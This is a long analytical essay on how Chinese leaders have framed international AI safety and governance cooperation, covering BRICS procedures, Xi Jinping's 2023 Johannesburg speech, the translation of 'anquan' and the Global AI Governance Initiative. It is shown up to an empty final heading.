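# Chinese leaders' statements on international AI safety cooperation, at BRICS summits and beyond

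## BRICS, and how to read a Chinese leader's statement on AI

BRICS is a consultative group of emerging economies. Brazil, Russia, India and China founded it, South Africa joined soon after, and by its own count it now has eleven members. In August 2023, at the BRICS summit in Johannesburg, President Xi Jinping of China announced a BRICS study group on artificial intelligence. Chinese leaders have since repeatedly asked the members to guard jointly against the risks of AI and to agree on frameworks and standards for governing it. They have made similar requests to the United Nations and to the international AI summits, and have discussed AI with the United States. How much such a request means depends on who makes it, what sort of document it appears in, the original Chinese wording, and what the other governments then accept.

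### Members, partners and the chair

The Council on Foreign Relations backgrounder *What Is the BRICS Group and Why Is It Expanding?* traces the name to a 2001 research paper by Jim O'Neill, an economist at Goldman Sachs, on the growth of the four "BRIC" economies. According to India's Ministry of External Affairs, the four foreign ministers first met in New York in 2006, and the leaders held their first summit in Yekaterinburg, Russia, in 2009. South Africa first attended a summit in 2011.

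BRICS had five members when Xi spoke at the Johannesburg summit, where its leaders invited six more countries to join. Argentina declined. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2024, and Indonesia followed a year later. Saudi Arabia's status is unclear. Brazil and India, which chaired the group in 2025 and 2026, both list it as a member, but the Saudi government has never consistently confirmed that it joined, and its foreign minister attended the 2026 summit as the representative of an "invited country". Published totals therefore vary. *Life After Expansion* (Dória and de Carvalho, 2025), a study for the South African Institute of International Affairs, counts ten members. The official BRICS Brasil *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS* also gives the number as ten, but it lists eleven countries.

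BRICS also has ten partner countries: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. The leaders created this category at Kazan, Russia, in October 2024. Partners attend sessions of the summit and of the foreign ministers' meetings. They have no vote, but they may endorse the final texts, so a BRICS text on AI can have endorsers beyond the members who wrote it.

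The BRICS chair changes every January. The country that holds it hosts the summit and sets the priorities, and in 2025 Brazil made AI governance one of its six priorities. Xi announced in New Delhi that China will take the chair in 2027, according to *Xi urges BRICS to stand on right side of history* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

BRICS has no founding treaty, no budget of its own and no permanent secretariat. Nothing happens to a member that ignores a declaration. Dória and de Carvalho count more than 180 BRICS mechanisms, including working groups. The group's unpublished 2021 rules let each chair create more and give no guidance on closing any down. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted reports that many of the 180 working groups failed to meet in 2025. BRICS also has no central archive, and a chair's website often disappears when the chair's year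 ends. If there is no record of what became of a BRICS study group on AI, it may be that nothing happened or that nobody kept the page.

### What one objection can do

BRICS decides by consensus, so any member can block a joint declaration, as The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) explains. But in practice, members bargain down to the least that all can accept, according to Dória and de Carvalho, who find that a disputed subject is usually handled in one of three ways.

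When BRICS members disagree on an issue, they may drop it, as they do with territorial disputes such as the one between India and China. They may water it down. Brazil and India want permanent seats on the UN Security Council, but the 2025 declaration records only Chinese and Russian support for their "aspirations" to "play a greater role". Or they may put it off and add a little each year. In 2023 the leaders only asked finance ministers to consider payments in local currencies, and by 2025 they had a task force and a technical report to welcome.

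Sometimes BRICS members cannot agree on a joint text. Their foreign ministers failed to agree on one in April 2025, reportedly because of the Security Council question. They failed again in May 2026, and India instead issued a chair's statement with reservations in the footnotes, as *The Delhi Meeting* in India's World recounts.

Objecting can isolate a member, though. Brazil had well-known doubts about enlargement in 2023, and India and to some degree South Africa shared them. All three gave way under pressure from other heads of state to avoid isolation. As a compromise, they got the partner category, which slowed the growth in full members.

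A Chinese proposal on AI therefore reaches a leaders' declaration only in a form that India, Brazil and the other members will accept. India matters most because it competes with China for leadership of the Global South, the political grouping of developing and emerging countries. When a demand in Xi's speech appears in weaker form in the declaration, a likely reason is that another member objected. Readers usually have to guess which government it was, since the drafts seldom become public.

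### Which documents carry weight

The order below runs from the text that commits states most firmly to the one that commits them least. It is a rule of thumb, since no official ranking exists.

| Kind of text | Whose position it is | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | The states that sign | Legal duties, once it is in force and only for those that join |
| Joint declaration | All members, at the level all could accept | A political promise without enforcement |
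| Speech by the president | China's top leadership | A public position that other governments can hold China to |
| Speech by the premier or a vice-premier | The leadership, usually within a line that Xi has set | The same, with less authority behind it |
| Foreign ministry position paper | The ministry, on the government's behalf | A negotiating position, often the most detailed of the five |

For a reader who wants to know what China itself wants, the president's speech matters more than any declaration that ten other governments have edited. Xi is also general secretary of the Communist Party, which stands above the state, so a phrase gains authority when he adopts it. Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives an example in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). In 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry called for AI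 to stay "always under human control". Sheehan treats that as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles, which included nearly the same words and so gave them the top leadership's endorsement.

That initiative also shows how the categories overlap. Xi announced it in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, and a ministry spokesperson explained it the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), so the text comes from the ministry but carries the president's authority. A title can also overstate a document's standing. A conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), though its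 title suggests that the world's governments adopted it.

Who speaks for China depends on the venue. Xi attended every annual BRICS summit after taking power in 2013 until July 2025, when his office cited a scheduling conflict and Premier Li Qiang, the head of government, went to Rio de Janeiro instead. China sent Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, describes him as one of the country's top seven officials and reports that he warned there against unrestrained competition in AI. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, represented China at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

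### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), where English has "safety" and "security". A seat belt and a door lock both provide *anquan*. The translator's choice changes what a sentence seems to be about. English readers associate "AI safety" with accidents or a system that escapes human control, and "AI security" with hackers and spies or the stability of the state.

Official translators render *anquan* sometimes as "security" and sometimes as "safety". The Chinese text of the 2023 initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, asks states to weigh development and *anquan* equally, which the ministry's English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), translates as "equal emphasis on development and security". A few lines later, the Chinese text lists *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness as qualities AI should have. The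 same list appears in English in the 2025 action plan, Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf's *Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)* (2025), with "safety" as the first item. The same sentence then expresses hope for a digital future that is both "safe, and secure".

Word order can also change between Chinese and English. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes uses the English name China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) prints next to the English one, puts development before safety and describes a research network.

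A larger case is the Communist Party's economic blueprint of July 2024, the decision of its Third Plenum. In the official English translation, the Party calls on China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more direct translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds much more like a regulator. Sheehan used the clause's position in the document to work out which meaning of *anquan* the Party intended. The clause follows food and drug safety and biosafety, in a passage that also covers disaster relief, while another section briefly mentions the politics of AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded that the Party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though it is unclear which ones.

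China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading too much agreement into such language. As evidence, it cites standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. They require AI developers to test their models against 31 risks, using at least 2,000 questions that are refreshed monthly. The first risk listed is violating "core socialist values". Ten of the seventeen companies that signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024 helped draft the standards.

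The two readings rest on different documents, so they conflict less than they seem to. In an interview with the China Media Project, Sheehan agreed that when the Party spoke of AI *anquan*, it used to mean mostly ideological and content security, but he argued that this had begun to change. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) likewise names control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. Readers have to judge the meaning of *anquan* from the surrounding words each time, and in diplomatic texts those words are often stock phrases.

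### Three stock phrases

"Development and security" places economic growth and *anquan* side by side. A speaker who uses the phrase rejects treating AI only as a danger to contain, but doesn't promise any particular safeguard. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), a commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes China's approach as a balance between development and security, and not "solely" risk control. The two need not get equal weight, so a government can act consistently with the phrase and still build AI as fast as it can. Sheehan quotes an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

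"Consensus-based" describes the rules that China wants. The Chinese text of the 2023 initiative calls for AI governance frameworks, standards and norms that enjoy "broad consensus" (广泛共识). This is a looser test than the BRICS rule, under which one member can block a text, and the initiative does not set how many states must agree. China is committing to a procedure in which many states agree on the rules, rather than a few writing them for everyone else. It has its own reason to insist on this, since its officials have often said they worry about being shut out of international rule-making. The promise is also easy to keep, because no state, including China, is bound by a consensus until one exists. "Standards" does not necessarily mean technical standards, the published specifications for how engineers build or test a system. The Chinese text pairs the word with *guifan*, norms of conduct.

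The third phrase, "a community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体), is the slogan of Xi's foreign policy. English versions vary between "mankind", "humankind" and "humanity", while the Chinese stays the same. The phrase contains no duty, but a state that accepts it in a joint text accepts China's vocabulary for world order, which is why diplomats fight over it. The Diplomat's *‘A Community of Shared Future’* (2017) reported that the phrase first entered UN security resolutions in 2017.

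For years India has resisted Xi Jinping's slogan about a common future. In June 2020 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States in objecting to the words "shared vision for a common future" in a UN anniversary declaration. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that the six countries saw the phrase as a deliberate echo of Xi. They accepted "for the common future of present and coming generations" instead. A Chinese diplomat defended the slogan in the state magazine Beijing Review as "a neutral term without any ideological undertone".

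When India chaired BRICS in 2026, the leaders wrote of a "brighter shared future for the international community", according to the text reprinted in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). This is close to Xi's wording but omits his phrase "community with a shared future".

The slogan is routine in Chinese AI documents. It appears in the 2023 initiative and in the "AI+" cooperation proposal that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in September 2025, where it introduces a passage about economic growth.

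### Which risks?

A Chinese leader who asks other states to join in preventing AI risks may mean any of at least five dangers. Three of them fall under AI safety in its usual international sense, which is the prevention of serious harm from AI systems. The clearest Chinese account of them is a domestic document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which Sheehan and Singer analyse. The framework is non-binding guidance from bodies under the internet regulator.

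States find it easiest to agree on the danger of misuse. The 2023 initiative names terrorists, extremists and transnational organised crime groups, and the framework adds the risk that such groups could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

Accidents get less attention in the diplomatic texts. The framework treats them partly as a problem of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a flaw in one such model can pass into everything others build on it.

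The framework proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, to guard against loss of human control. Concern about AI risk has also reached the Politburo, the Party's leading body. The official account of its April 2025 study session mentioned "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response systems". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* rates this among the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to that date.

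Political and social instability is different because the danger may come from another government. In the 2023 initiative, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs and "social order" (社会秩序). At home, the same worry extends to what chatbots tell citizens, and since 2025 the framework has also covered job losses.

The last danger is exclusion, in which most countries remain customers of a technology that a few others own and regulate. The 2023 initiative says that every state, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. This concern has the widest appeal in BRICS, and the remedy for it is to spread AI more widely. That can work against the remedies for the other dangers. For example, open-weight models are among the cheapest ways to spread the technology to poorer countries,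 but the framework warns that they also make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

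## From the first statements to Xi's proposal in Johannesburg, 2017 to August 2023

Chinese officials had been asking for international cooperation on AI for six years before Xi raised it at the Johannesburg summit, and the BRICS leaders had agreed on a paragraph about AI's risks in 2022. The official English text of Xi's speech has only four sentences on AI. They matter because China's president used them to ask BRICS directly for shared rules, and because Chinese officials have reused the wording since.

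### Early Chinese statements

China's State Council, the cabinet, issued a national plan for AI in July 2017. Most of it concerns research and industry, with the aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A short passage commits China to take part in the global governance of AI, to study problems that all countries share, such as robot safety, and to cooperate on laws and international rules. The plan does not propose who should write those rules.

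Xi took up the subject in September 2018, in a letter to the first World AI Conference in Shanghai. He wrote that AI raised new questions of law, security, employment, ethics and government, and that countries needed to address them together. He added that China was willing to join others in developing the technology, protecting *anquan* and sharing the results. At the G20 summit of November 2020, he asked for more dialogue on AI and supported putting the G20's AI principles into practice. The G20 had taken those principles from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, so Xi was then willing to build on rules that others had drafted.

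The foreign ministry went into more detail. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons in Geneva, asking states, especially the major powers, not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. In a November 2022 paper on AI ethics, it called for an international agreement on the ethics of AI, and for governance frameworks, standards and norms that many countries could accept. Xi used nearly the same phrase in Johannesburg nine months later. Like "always under human control", it had been used at a lower level of the state before it appeared in the president's own statements.

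In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo mentioned AI at a meeting mainly about the economy. In the official summary's only sentence on AI, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing general-purpose AI, foster innovation and guard against risks, which it did not specify.

### What the BRICS leaders agreed in 2022

China chaired BRICS in 2022, and the summit's Beijing Declaration contains a long paragraph on digital technology, most of it about AI. BRICS (2022) expressed concern there about privacy, manipulation, bias, interaction between people and robots, employment, and "effects and singularity". The words "of autonomy" were probably left out by mistake, since the communications ministers wrote "effects of autonomy, and singularity" when they reused the list two years later in BRICS (2024).

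"Singularity" usually means a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control the result. The word is surprising in a text by five heads of state and government, who adopted it some months before ChatGPT was released. BRICS leaders were therefore already worried about loss of control before Xi spoke in Johannesburg, though they did not explain what they meant by the word.

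In response to these concerns, the leaders encouraged members to share best practices and carry out a comparative study "toward developing a common governance approach". This approach would guide members on the ethical and responsible use of AI "while facilitating the development of AI". The leaders did not require members to adopt anything, and they set no date for the study.

In the same declaration, the leaders encouraged the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, which is a body for research cooperation on communications technology, and a newer digital task force to "make suitable working plans at an early date". This suggests that neither had such a plan yet. The leaders also wanted these two bodies and two working groups on digital matters to avoid duplicating one another's work. A year later, the institute began hosting the AI study group.

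### Where AI comes in the Johannesburg speech

Xi addressed the summit on 23 August 2023. The presidents of South Africa and Brazil and India's prime minister attended in person, and President Putin of Russia took part online. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, Xi (2023) discussed AI in the part on political and security cooperation, after the war in Ukraine and a call for political settlements in the world's "hotspot issues". He discussed the digital economy in a separate part on business and finance. The Beijing Declaration had put its AI paragraph under sustainable development, next to food security and space satellites.

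The move suggests that Beijing had begun to treat AI as a matter of international security as well as growth. It shows little more than that, because Xi did not link AI to any of the conflicts he had just mentioned and did not refer to weapons.

Xi also offered no Chinese money or facilities for AI, and the subject of every request in the AI passage is "we". Elsewhere in the speech, he said China would set up a science and innovation park for BRICS, explore a platform for sharing satellite data, and work with others on a framework for industrial cooperation.

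### The study group

Xi said BRICS countries "have agreed" to launch the study group "at an early date", but did not say when or at which BRICS meeting they had agreed. In the rest of the passage, he made requests.

The English text places the group in the Institute of Future Networks. The Chinese text, which Xinhua released and Fujian Daily (2023) printed under the title *团结协作谋发展 勇于担当促和平*, does not mention the institute. In that version, the members have agreed to start the group's "work" (工作) as soon as possible, as if the group already formally existed.

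*BRICS bloc commits to secure, equitable artificial intelligence* (Moyo, 2023) dates the group's host institute to 2016 and describes its purpose as practical cooperation in information and communications technology. Twelve days after Xi's speech, the institute was due to present its achievements at a forum on future networks. The draft agenda, ITU's *2023 BRICS Forum on Future Networks Innovation* (2023), allows fifteen minutes for this and lists a minister or vice-minister from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as the first speaker. So although Xi presented AI as a security subject, the group belonged to the telecommunications officials. The national security advisers, whose BRICS meetings he had praised a few lines earlier, got no task on AI.

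Xi asked the members to let the study group "play its full role" but did not say what that role was. Nor did he say who would sit on the group, chair it or fund it, or whether it should produce a report, write a set of standards or only hold meetings. Its relation to his other requests is also uncertain, and the English and Chinese versions differ on this point. The English puts the study group and the exchange of information in one sentence, and risks and governance in the next. The Chinese puts all of these in a single sentence that opens with the study group's role, so a Chinese reader can more easily take the group to be the means of doing everything else. Neither version gives the group power to write rules, and its Chinese name, 研究组, means simply "research group".

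The study group was formed, although BRICS' record had given some reason to doubt that it would be. BRICS had earlier proposed an undersea communications cable that would bypass the United States and Europe, and had reportedly discussed an internet of its own, but neither materialised, according to World Politics Review's *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too*. In their 2024 declaration, the communications ministers called the study group "established" and described it as one channel through which members could cooperate on AI. In August 2026 the institute's council was still hearing updates from it, according to Outlook Business' *AI, digital ecosystem integration discussed at BRICS working group meeting in Pune*.

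### Information, risks and rules

Xi's least novel request was for the BRICS countries to "step up information exchange and technological cooperation", since the Beijing Declaration had already supported "information exchanges and technical cooperation on AI technology". He didn't say what information he meant, so his wording could cover accident reports, safety test results, draft laws or only non-sensitive material such as lists of research projects.

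Technological cooperation had a more obvious use for China. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and two weeks before the summit President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Moyo, citing the consultancy Preqin, reports that AI investment in the year to mid-June was $26.6 billion in the United States and $4 billion in China. Xi told the same audience to oppose "decoupling" and the disruption of supply chains. He did not directly link those complaints to AI in the speech, but partners in Brazil, India or South Africa would have been worth more to Chinese companies then than a few years before.

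On safety, Xi asked BRICS countries to "jointly fend off risks", but he did not say which risks. A listener could take this to mean any of the five dangers that Chinese leaders refer to at various times, from terrorists misusing a chatbot to poor countries losing access to the technology. The English "fend off" also suggests defence against an outside attacker, while the Chinese, 共同做好风险防范, is closer to "do a good job together of preventing risks". Xi did not say what a government would have to do to meet the request. It might warn its partners about a dangerous model, test models before release, or just continue what it was already doing.

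This vagueness may have been deliberate. Five governments with different political systems can all agree to prevent risks if the risks are not listed, and a list from Xi might have raised the question of whether to include disinformation or political dissent. But BRICS leaders had agreed on a list in 2022, so naming risks was possible.

Xi's last request was for "AI governance frameworks and standards with broad-based consensus". The Chinese text pairs standards with norms of conduct (标准规范), as does the later Global AI Governance Initiative. A framework could range from a page of principles to a treaty. Xi did not mention a drafting committee, a deadline or a place for negotiations.

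It is also unclear whose consensus Xi wanted. In the AI passage the actors are the BRICS countries, which suggests an agreement among the five. Later in the speech, on global governance in general, he said that all countries must write international rules together, on the basis of the UN Charter. He objected to states that form exclusive groups and package "their own rules as international norms". By that standard, a BRICS framework for AI would need the agreement of many other countries to count as international. Two months later, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the Johannesburg sentence almost word for word, but called on "all countries" (各国) to act. This makes it more likely that Xi wanted a consensus among all countries, or at least that China came to want one. If so, BRICS was where China gathered its first supporters.

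### Secure, reliable, controllable, equitable

Xi proposed all this to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". In the Chinese text, states are to keep raising four qualities, 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性. Neither version contains a threshold that a system must reach, so a state could comply by making any improvement.

The first of the nouns is built on *anquan*, for which the translator chose "secure". That fits a passage about political and security cooperation. "Safe" would have been just as correct and might have led English readers to connect the speech with the debate on AI safety that Britain would take up at its summit in November.

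"Reliable" is the plainest of the four terms. A reliable system works as its makers intend, even in conditions they did not expect. The term covers accidents more naturally than any other in the speech.

"Controllable" can mean that the people who run an AI system can correct it or switch it off, which would cover the problem of losing control of AI. It can also mean that the state can supervise the technology and the companies that sell it. In a third sense, Chinese officials have long described equipment as "secure and controllable" (安全可控) when it does not depend on foreign suppliers who might cut off supplies or spy through it. Xi didn't say which meaning he intended. His speech doesn't include the words "human control", which Chinese documents had used before and would use again.

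"Equitable" is the word most likely to mislead a reader of the English, because it translates two different Chinese expressions. Xi repeatedly called for a "just and equitable" system of global governance, where the Chinese is 公正合理, literally "just and reasonable". For AI he used 公平性, "fairness", which is also engineers' word for an algorithm's unbiased treatment of people. The shared English word makes his wish for "equitable" AI look like part of his demand for a fairer distribution of power between states. 公平性 can also describe fair access among countries, and a BRICS audience would probably have welcomed that meaning more.

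### Other versions of the speech

In its summary of the summit, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) quotes Xi as asking BRICS to "help establish an international mechanism with wide participation" for AI, but this request appears in neither the full English text nor the full Chinese text of his speech. The summary also leaves out the study group, the most concrete item in the full text.

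The ministry probably worked from another draft. Its summary also differs from the full text in other places, such as a line against the idea of a "clash of civilizations" and praise for "BRICS plus" cooperation, meaning meetings to which the group invites other countries. The Cuban news agency Prensa Latina also mentions "BRICS plus" in its report of the speech, *China in BRICS calls for more cooperation, inclusion and respect* (2023), so journalists may have had the other version too. The full text is the better authority for what Xi asked, because the Chinese government released it as the speech itself. The extra request is still interesting because China proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025. If the phrase does come from an earlier draft, some officials were already thinking about such a body in the summer of 2023, and someone decided that the president should not yet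 ask for it.

News outlets shortened the passage and kept different parts of it. *Xi says BRICS countries agree to take quick action on AI research*, a two-sentence item from China's state broadcaster CGTN, mentions the study group and wider cooperation but not risks or rules. *BRICS should jointly work on AI standardization*, from Russia's state agency TASS, puts risks and standards first and calls the study group a "working group". It quotes Xi as wanting AI to be "secure, reliable and manageable" but omits "equitable", the one quality on the list with a clear appeal to countries that own little of the technology. Its headline also narrows "frameworks and standards" to standardisation, which sounds like a task for engineers.

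According to Xinhua's English report, which The Guardian Nigeria reprinted as *Xi says BRICS important force in shaping international landscape*, Xi said that AI can bring "huge development dividends" but also carries risks and challenges. The official texts contain no such remark and never mention the benefits of AI. The remark states a standard Chinese position, but it makes the speech sound more balanced than it does in the official texts.

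Prensa Latina reported that Xi had announced a new BRICS institute for AI, apparently because it conflated the study group with its host institute. TechCabal, an African technology site, reported that the group would "establish and monitor AI governance frameworks", but Xi gave it no monitoring role. Readers who relied on that report would have expected something like a regulator and judged the study group a failure by a standard that Xi never set.

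### What the other leaders accepted

Xi's speech committed only China, but Moyo's article uses it to support a headline that the BRICS bloc had committed itself to secure and equitable AI. The five leaders issued their joint text, the Johannesburg II Declaration, on the same day (BRICS, 2023).

There is little sign that the leaders spent much time on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary has a long paragraph on the views of Presidents Ramaphosa, Lula and Putin and Prime Minister Modi. It covers poverty, the enlargement of BRICS, reform of the international financial system and respect for each country's path to modernisation, but does not mention AI. The ministry had good reason to record any support from the other four for Xi's proposal.

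China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, passed over the subject as well when he gave a briefing two days after the speech. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Embark on a New Journey with Many Companions to Go Far Together* (2023) reports the briefing at length. Wang listed Xi's practical proposals for BRICS as the innovation park, the satellite data platform and the framework for industrial cooperation, but did not mention the AI study group. He called the invitation to six new members "the biggest highlight" of the summit. AI was evidently a minor item for China that week.

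The other members accepted the study group. With three of them present and the fourth listening online, Xi said that they had agreed to it, and the ministers' 2024 text confirms that the group existed. The speech shows only what China wanted on the frameworks and standards.

The text that all five leaders had adopted in 2022 was in some ways more specific than Xi's.

| | Beijing Declaration, June 2022 | Xi's speech, August 2023 |
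|---|---|---|
| Whose position | All five leaders | China |
| Where AI appears | Sustainable development | Political and security cooperation |
| Risks named | Privacy, manipulation, bias, human-robot interaction, employment, singularity | None |
| Qualities wanted in AI | Trustworthy, with transparency and accountability | Secure, reliable, controllable, equitable |
| Rules | A common approach to guide members on ethical and responsible use | Governance frameworks and standards with broad consensus |
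| Who does the work | The members, by sharing practices and comparing their approaches | The members, with a study group |

Xi added the study group and the demand for standards to what the BRICS leaders had said in 2022, and he called for rules with broad support instead of guidance for BRICS members. In 2022 the leaders had asked for special attention to "marginalized and vulnerable groups" and had treated the danger of AI partly as a risk to people's privacy and jobs. Xi left out both points and spoke only of states, not individuals.

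The change in vocabulary suggests the same thing. Citizens and customers can demand transparency and accountability from whoever runs a system, and those demands can embarrass a government that uses AI to watch its population. Such a government can more easily endorse reliability and control, which may explain why a Chinese speech would use those words instead. But China had accepted "transparency" and "accountability" a year earlier in a declaration issued under its chairmanship, and the BRICS communications ministers were still expressing concern about privacy, bias and singularity in 2024.

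## The Global AI Governance Initiative and the AI summits, from October 2023

On 18 October 2023, eight weeks after the Johannesburg summit, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which he made much the same request to every country. He announced it in Beijing at the third forum of the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. Two weeks later a Chinese vice-minister promoted it at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain held the first of a series of international AI summits. Three more have followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China attended all four and endorsed the outcome of every one except Seoul.

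### The launch

Xi had discussed AI under political and security cooperation in Johannesburg, but in Beijing he announced the initiative under science and technology, the fifth of eight steps he promised for the Belt and Road. According to China's Ministry of Commerce, that step also included raising the number of joint laboratories with partner countries to 100 within five years. Because Xi put AI under different headings in the two speeches, its place in any one speech is weak evidence of how Beijing classifies the subject.

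The initiative has a short preamble and eleven suggestions. The preamble repeats the Johannesburg sentence on risks, frameworks and standards. The Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs begins that sentence with "we reiterate" (我们重申), presenting the position as settled policy.

China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the text to the Secretary-General five days after the speech. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked for the text to be circulated as a General Assembly document, and the UN issued it a week later. Any member state can make such a request, and circulation does not mean that other members support the text. Zhang filed the initiative under five agenda items, including the ban on biological weapons, although the initiative does not mention biology.

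In early November, Gao Lin, a senior official of China's internet regulator, told a meeting of the national cybersecurity standards committee that the initiative should serve as a guiding framework for developing standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

### The text, by subject

The foreign ministry's spokesperson divided the initiative into development, security and governance. The table below sorts its main subjects by whether they would prevent harm or widen access to AI, and by whether an outsider could tell if a government had complied.

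| Subject | Kind of point | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Safety | No, because China does not define control |
| Risk grading and testing | Safety | Only whether a country has such a system |
| Data and privacy | Safety, for individuals | Only whether a country has the laws |
| Sovereignty | Protection from foreign companies and governments | Yes, if a company breaks local law |
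| Technology blocs and export barriers | Access | Yes, since governments publish most export controls |
| Role of the United Nations | Rule-making | Yes, from votes and statements |
| Voice of developing countries | Access and rule-making | Partly, but China sets no amount of aid or number of seats |

The Global AI Governance Initiative says that "R&D entities", meaning the companies and laboratories that develop AI, should keep it under human control, make it more explainable and predictable, and ensure that it can be reviewed, monitored and traced. The Initiative does not describe what developers should do if they lose control of a system, or how to tell in advance that this might happen, so a company could claim to comply until something visibly went wrong.

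China's initiative calls for a testing system "based on AI risk levels", with "tiered and category-based management". Under such a system, officials place each kind of AI in a risk class and treat the higher classes more strictly. The European Union was then negotiating a law based on the same principle. The initiative does not list the classes, give an example of a high-risk system or specify who would do the testing.

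Chinese officials could be much more exact. One week before Xi's speech, the cybersecurity standards committee published a draft standard for generative AI services, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Reviewers would check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent would have to pass. They would also put 1,000 test questions to the model, which would need a pass rate of at least 90 per cent. The draft listed violations of socialist values first among the risks, as the standards of March 2025 later did, so China could hardly have offered it to other countries unchanged.

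The Global AI Governance Initiative calls on governments to protect privacy by "gradually" establishing laws, and opposes the theft, leaking and "other illegal collection" of personal information. This wording does not cover surveillance that a country's own law permits. The Initiative also calls on developers to avoid bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender.

The Global AI Governance Initiative gives sovereignty a more practical meaning than most diplomatic texts do, saying that companies that supply AI to another country should strictly obey its laws. The Chinese version adds that they should accept its legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖), which the English omits. This would apply to Chinese exporters too, so a Chinese chatbot company would have to answer to courts in Brazil or Italy. On political interference, the Chinese version opposes using "superiority" in AI technology (技术优势)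 to manipulate opinion in other countries, while the English refers only to AI technologies. The Chinese wording points more clearly at the country ahead in AI, which in 2023 was the United States.

On access, China asks for shared knowledge and open-source technology. The English version uses "we call for", but the Chinese uses the milder "encourage" (鼓励). China also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the disruption of the supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions and similar restrictions that the UN Security Council has not approved. The Chinese text describes both the obstruction and the disruption as "malicious" (恶意). The English version omits this word, which makes it less accusatory.

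In the initiative, China supports "discussions" at the United Nations on establishing an international institution to govern AI, but does not propose one. Concordia AI found it unclear what sort of institution China might support, but expected Beijing to seek a strong presence in it for developing countries. China also calls for "consensus-based decision-making". UN bodies use the Chinese term, 协商一致, when they adopt a text without objection. This standard is stricter than the "broad consensus" in the preamble and, as in BRICS, would let any member block a rule.

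China wants developing countries to have more representation, "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", and assistance from abroad. It does not promise any money, equipment or training itself.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November. He said that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size and scale", according to Reuters, and offered more dialogue on AI safety "with all sides". He also called for AI to remain under human control, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

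In November, Vice-Minister Wu said publicly that China would contribute to an international mechanism with broad participation, and Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* includes this in the delegation's position. The foreign ministry had attributed almost the same statement to Xi in Johannesburg ten weeks earlier, although the full text of his speech does not contain it.

China endorsed the summit's declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said afterwards that China had "ended up signing the same communique that everyone else did". Brazil and India also endorsed it, but the other two BRICS members at the time, Russia and South Africa, are not on the list of countries represented.

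On the second day, Britain held a smaller meeting for "like-minded" participants and did not list China among them. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's science ministry said the following day that Wu had attended, although he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records the meeting's result, names ten countries and the European Union, together with AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as supporting joint work between governments and developers on testing. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list.

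### How the two texts compare

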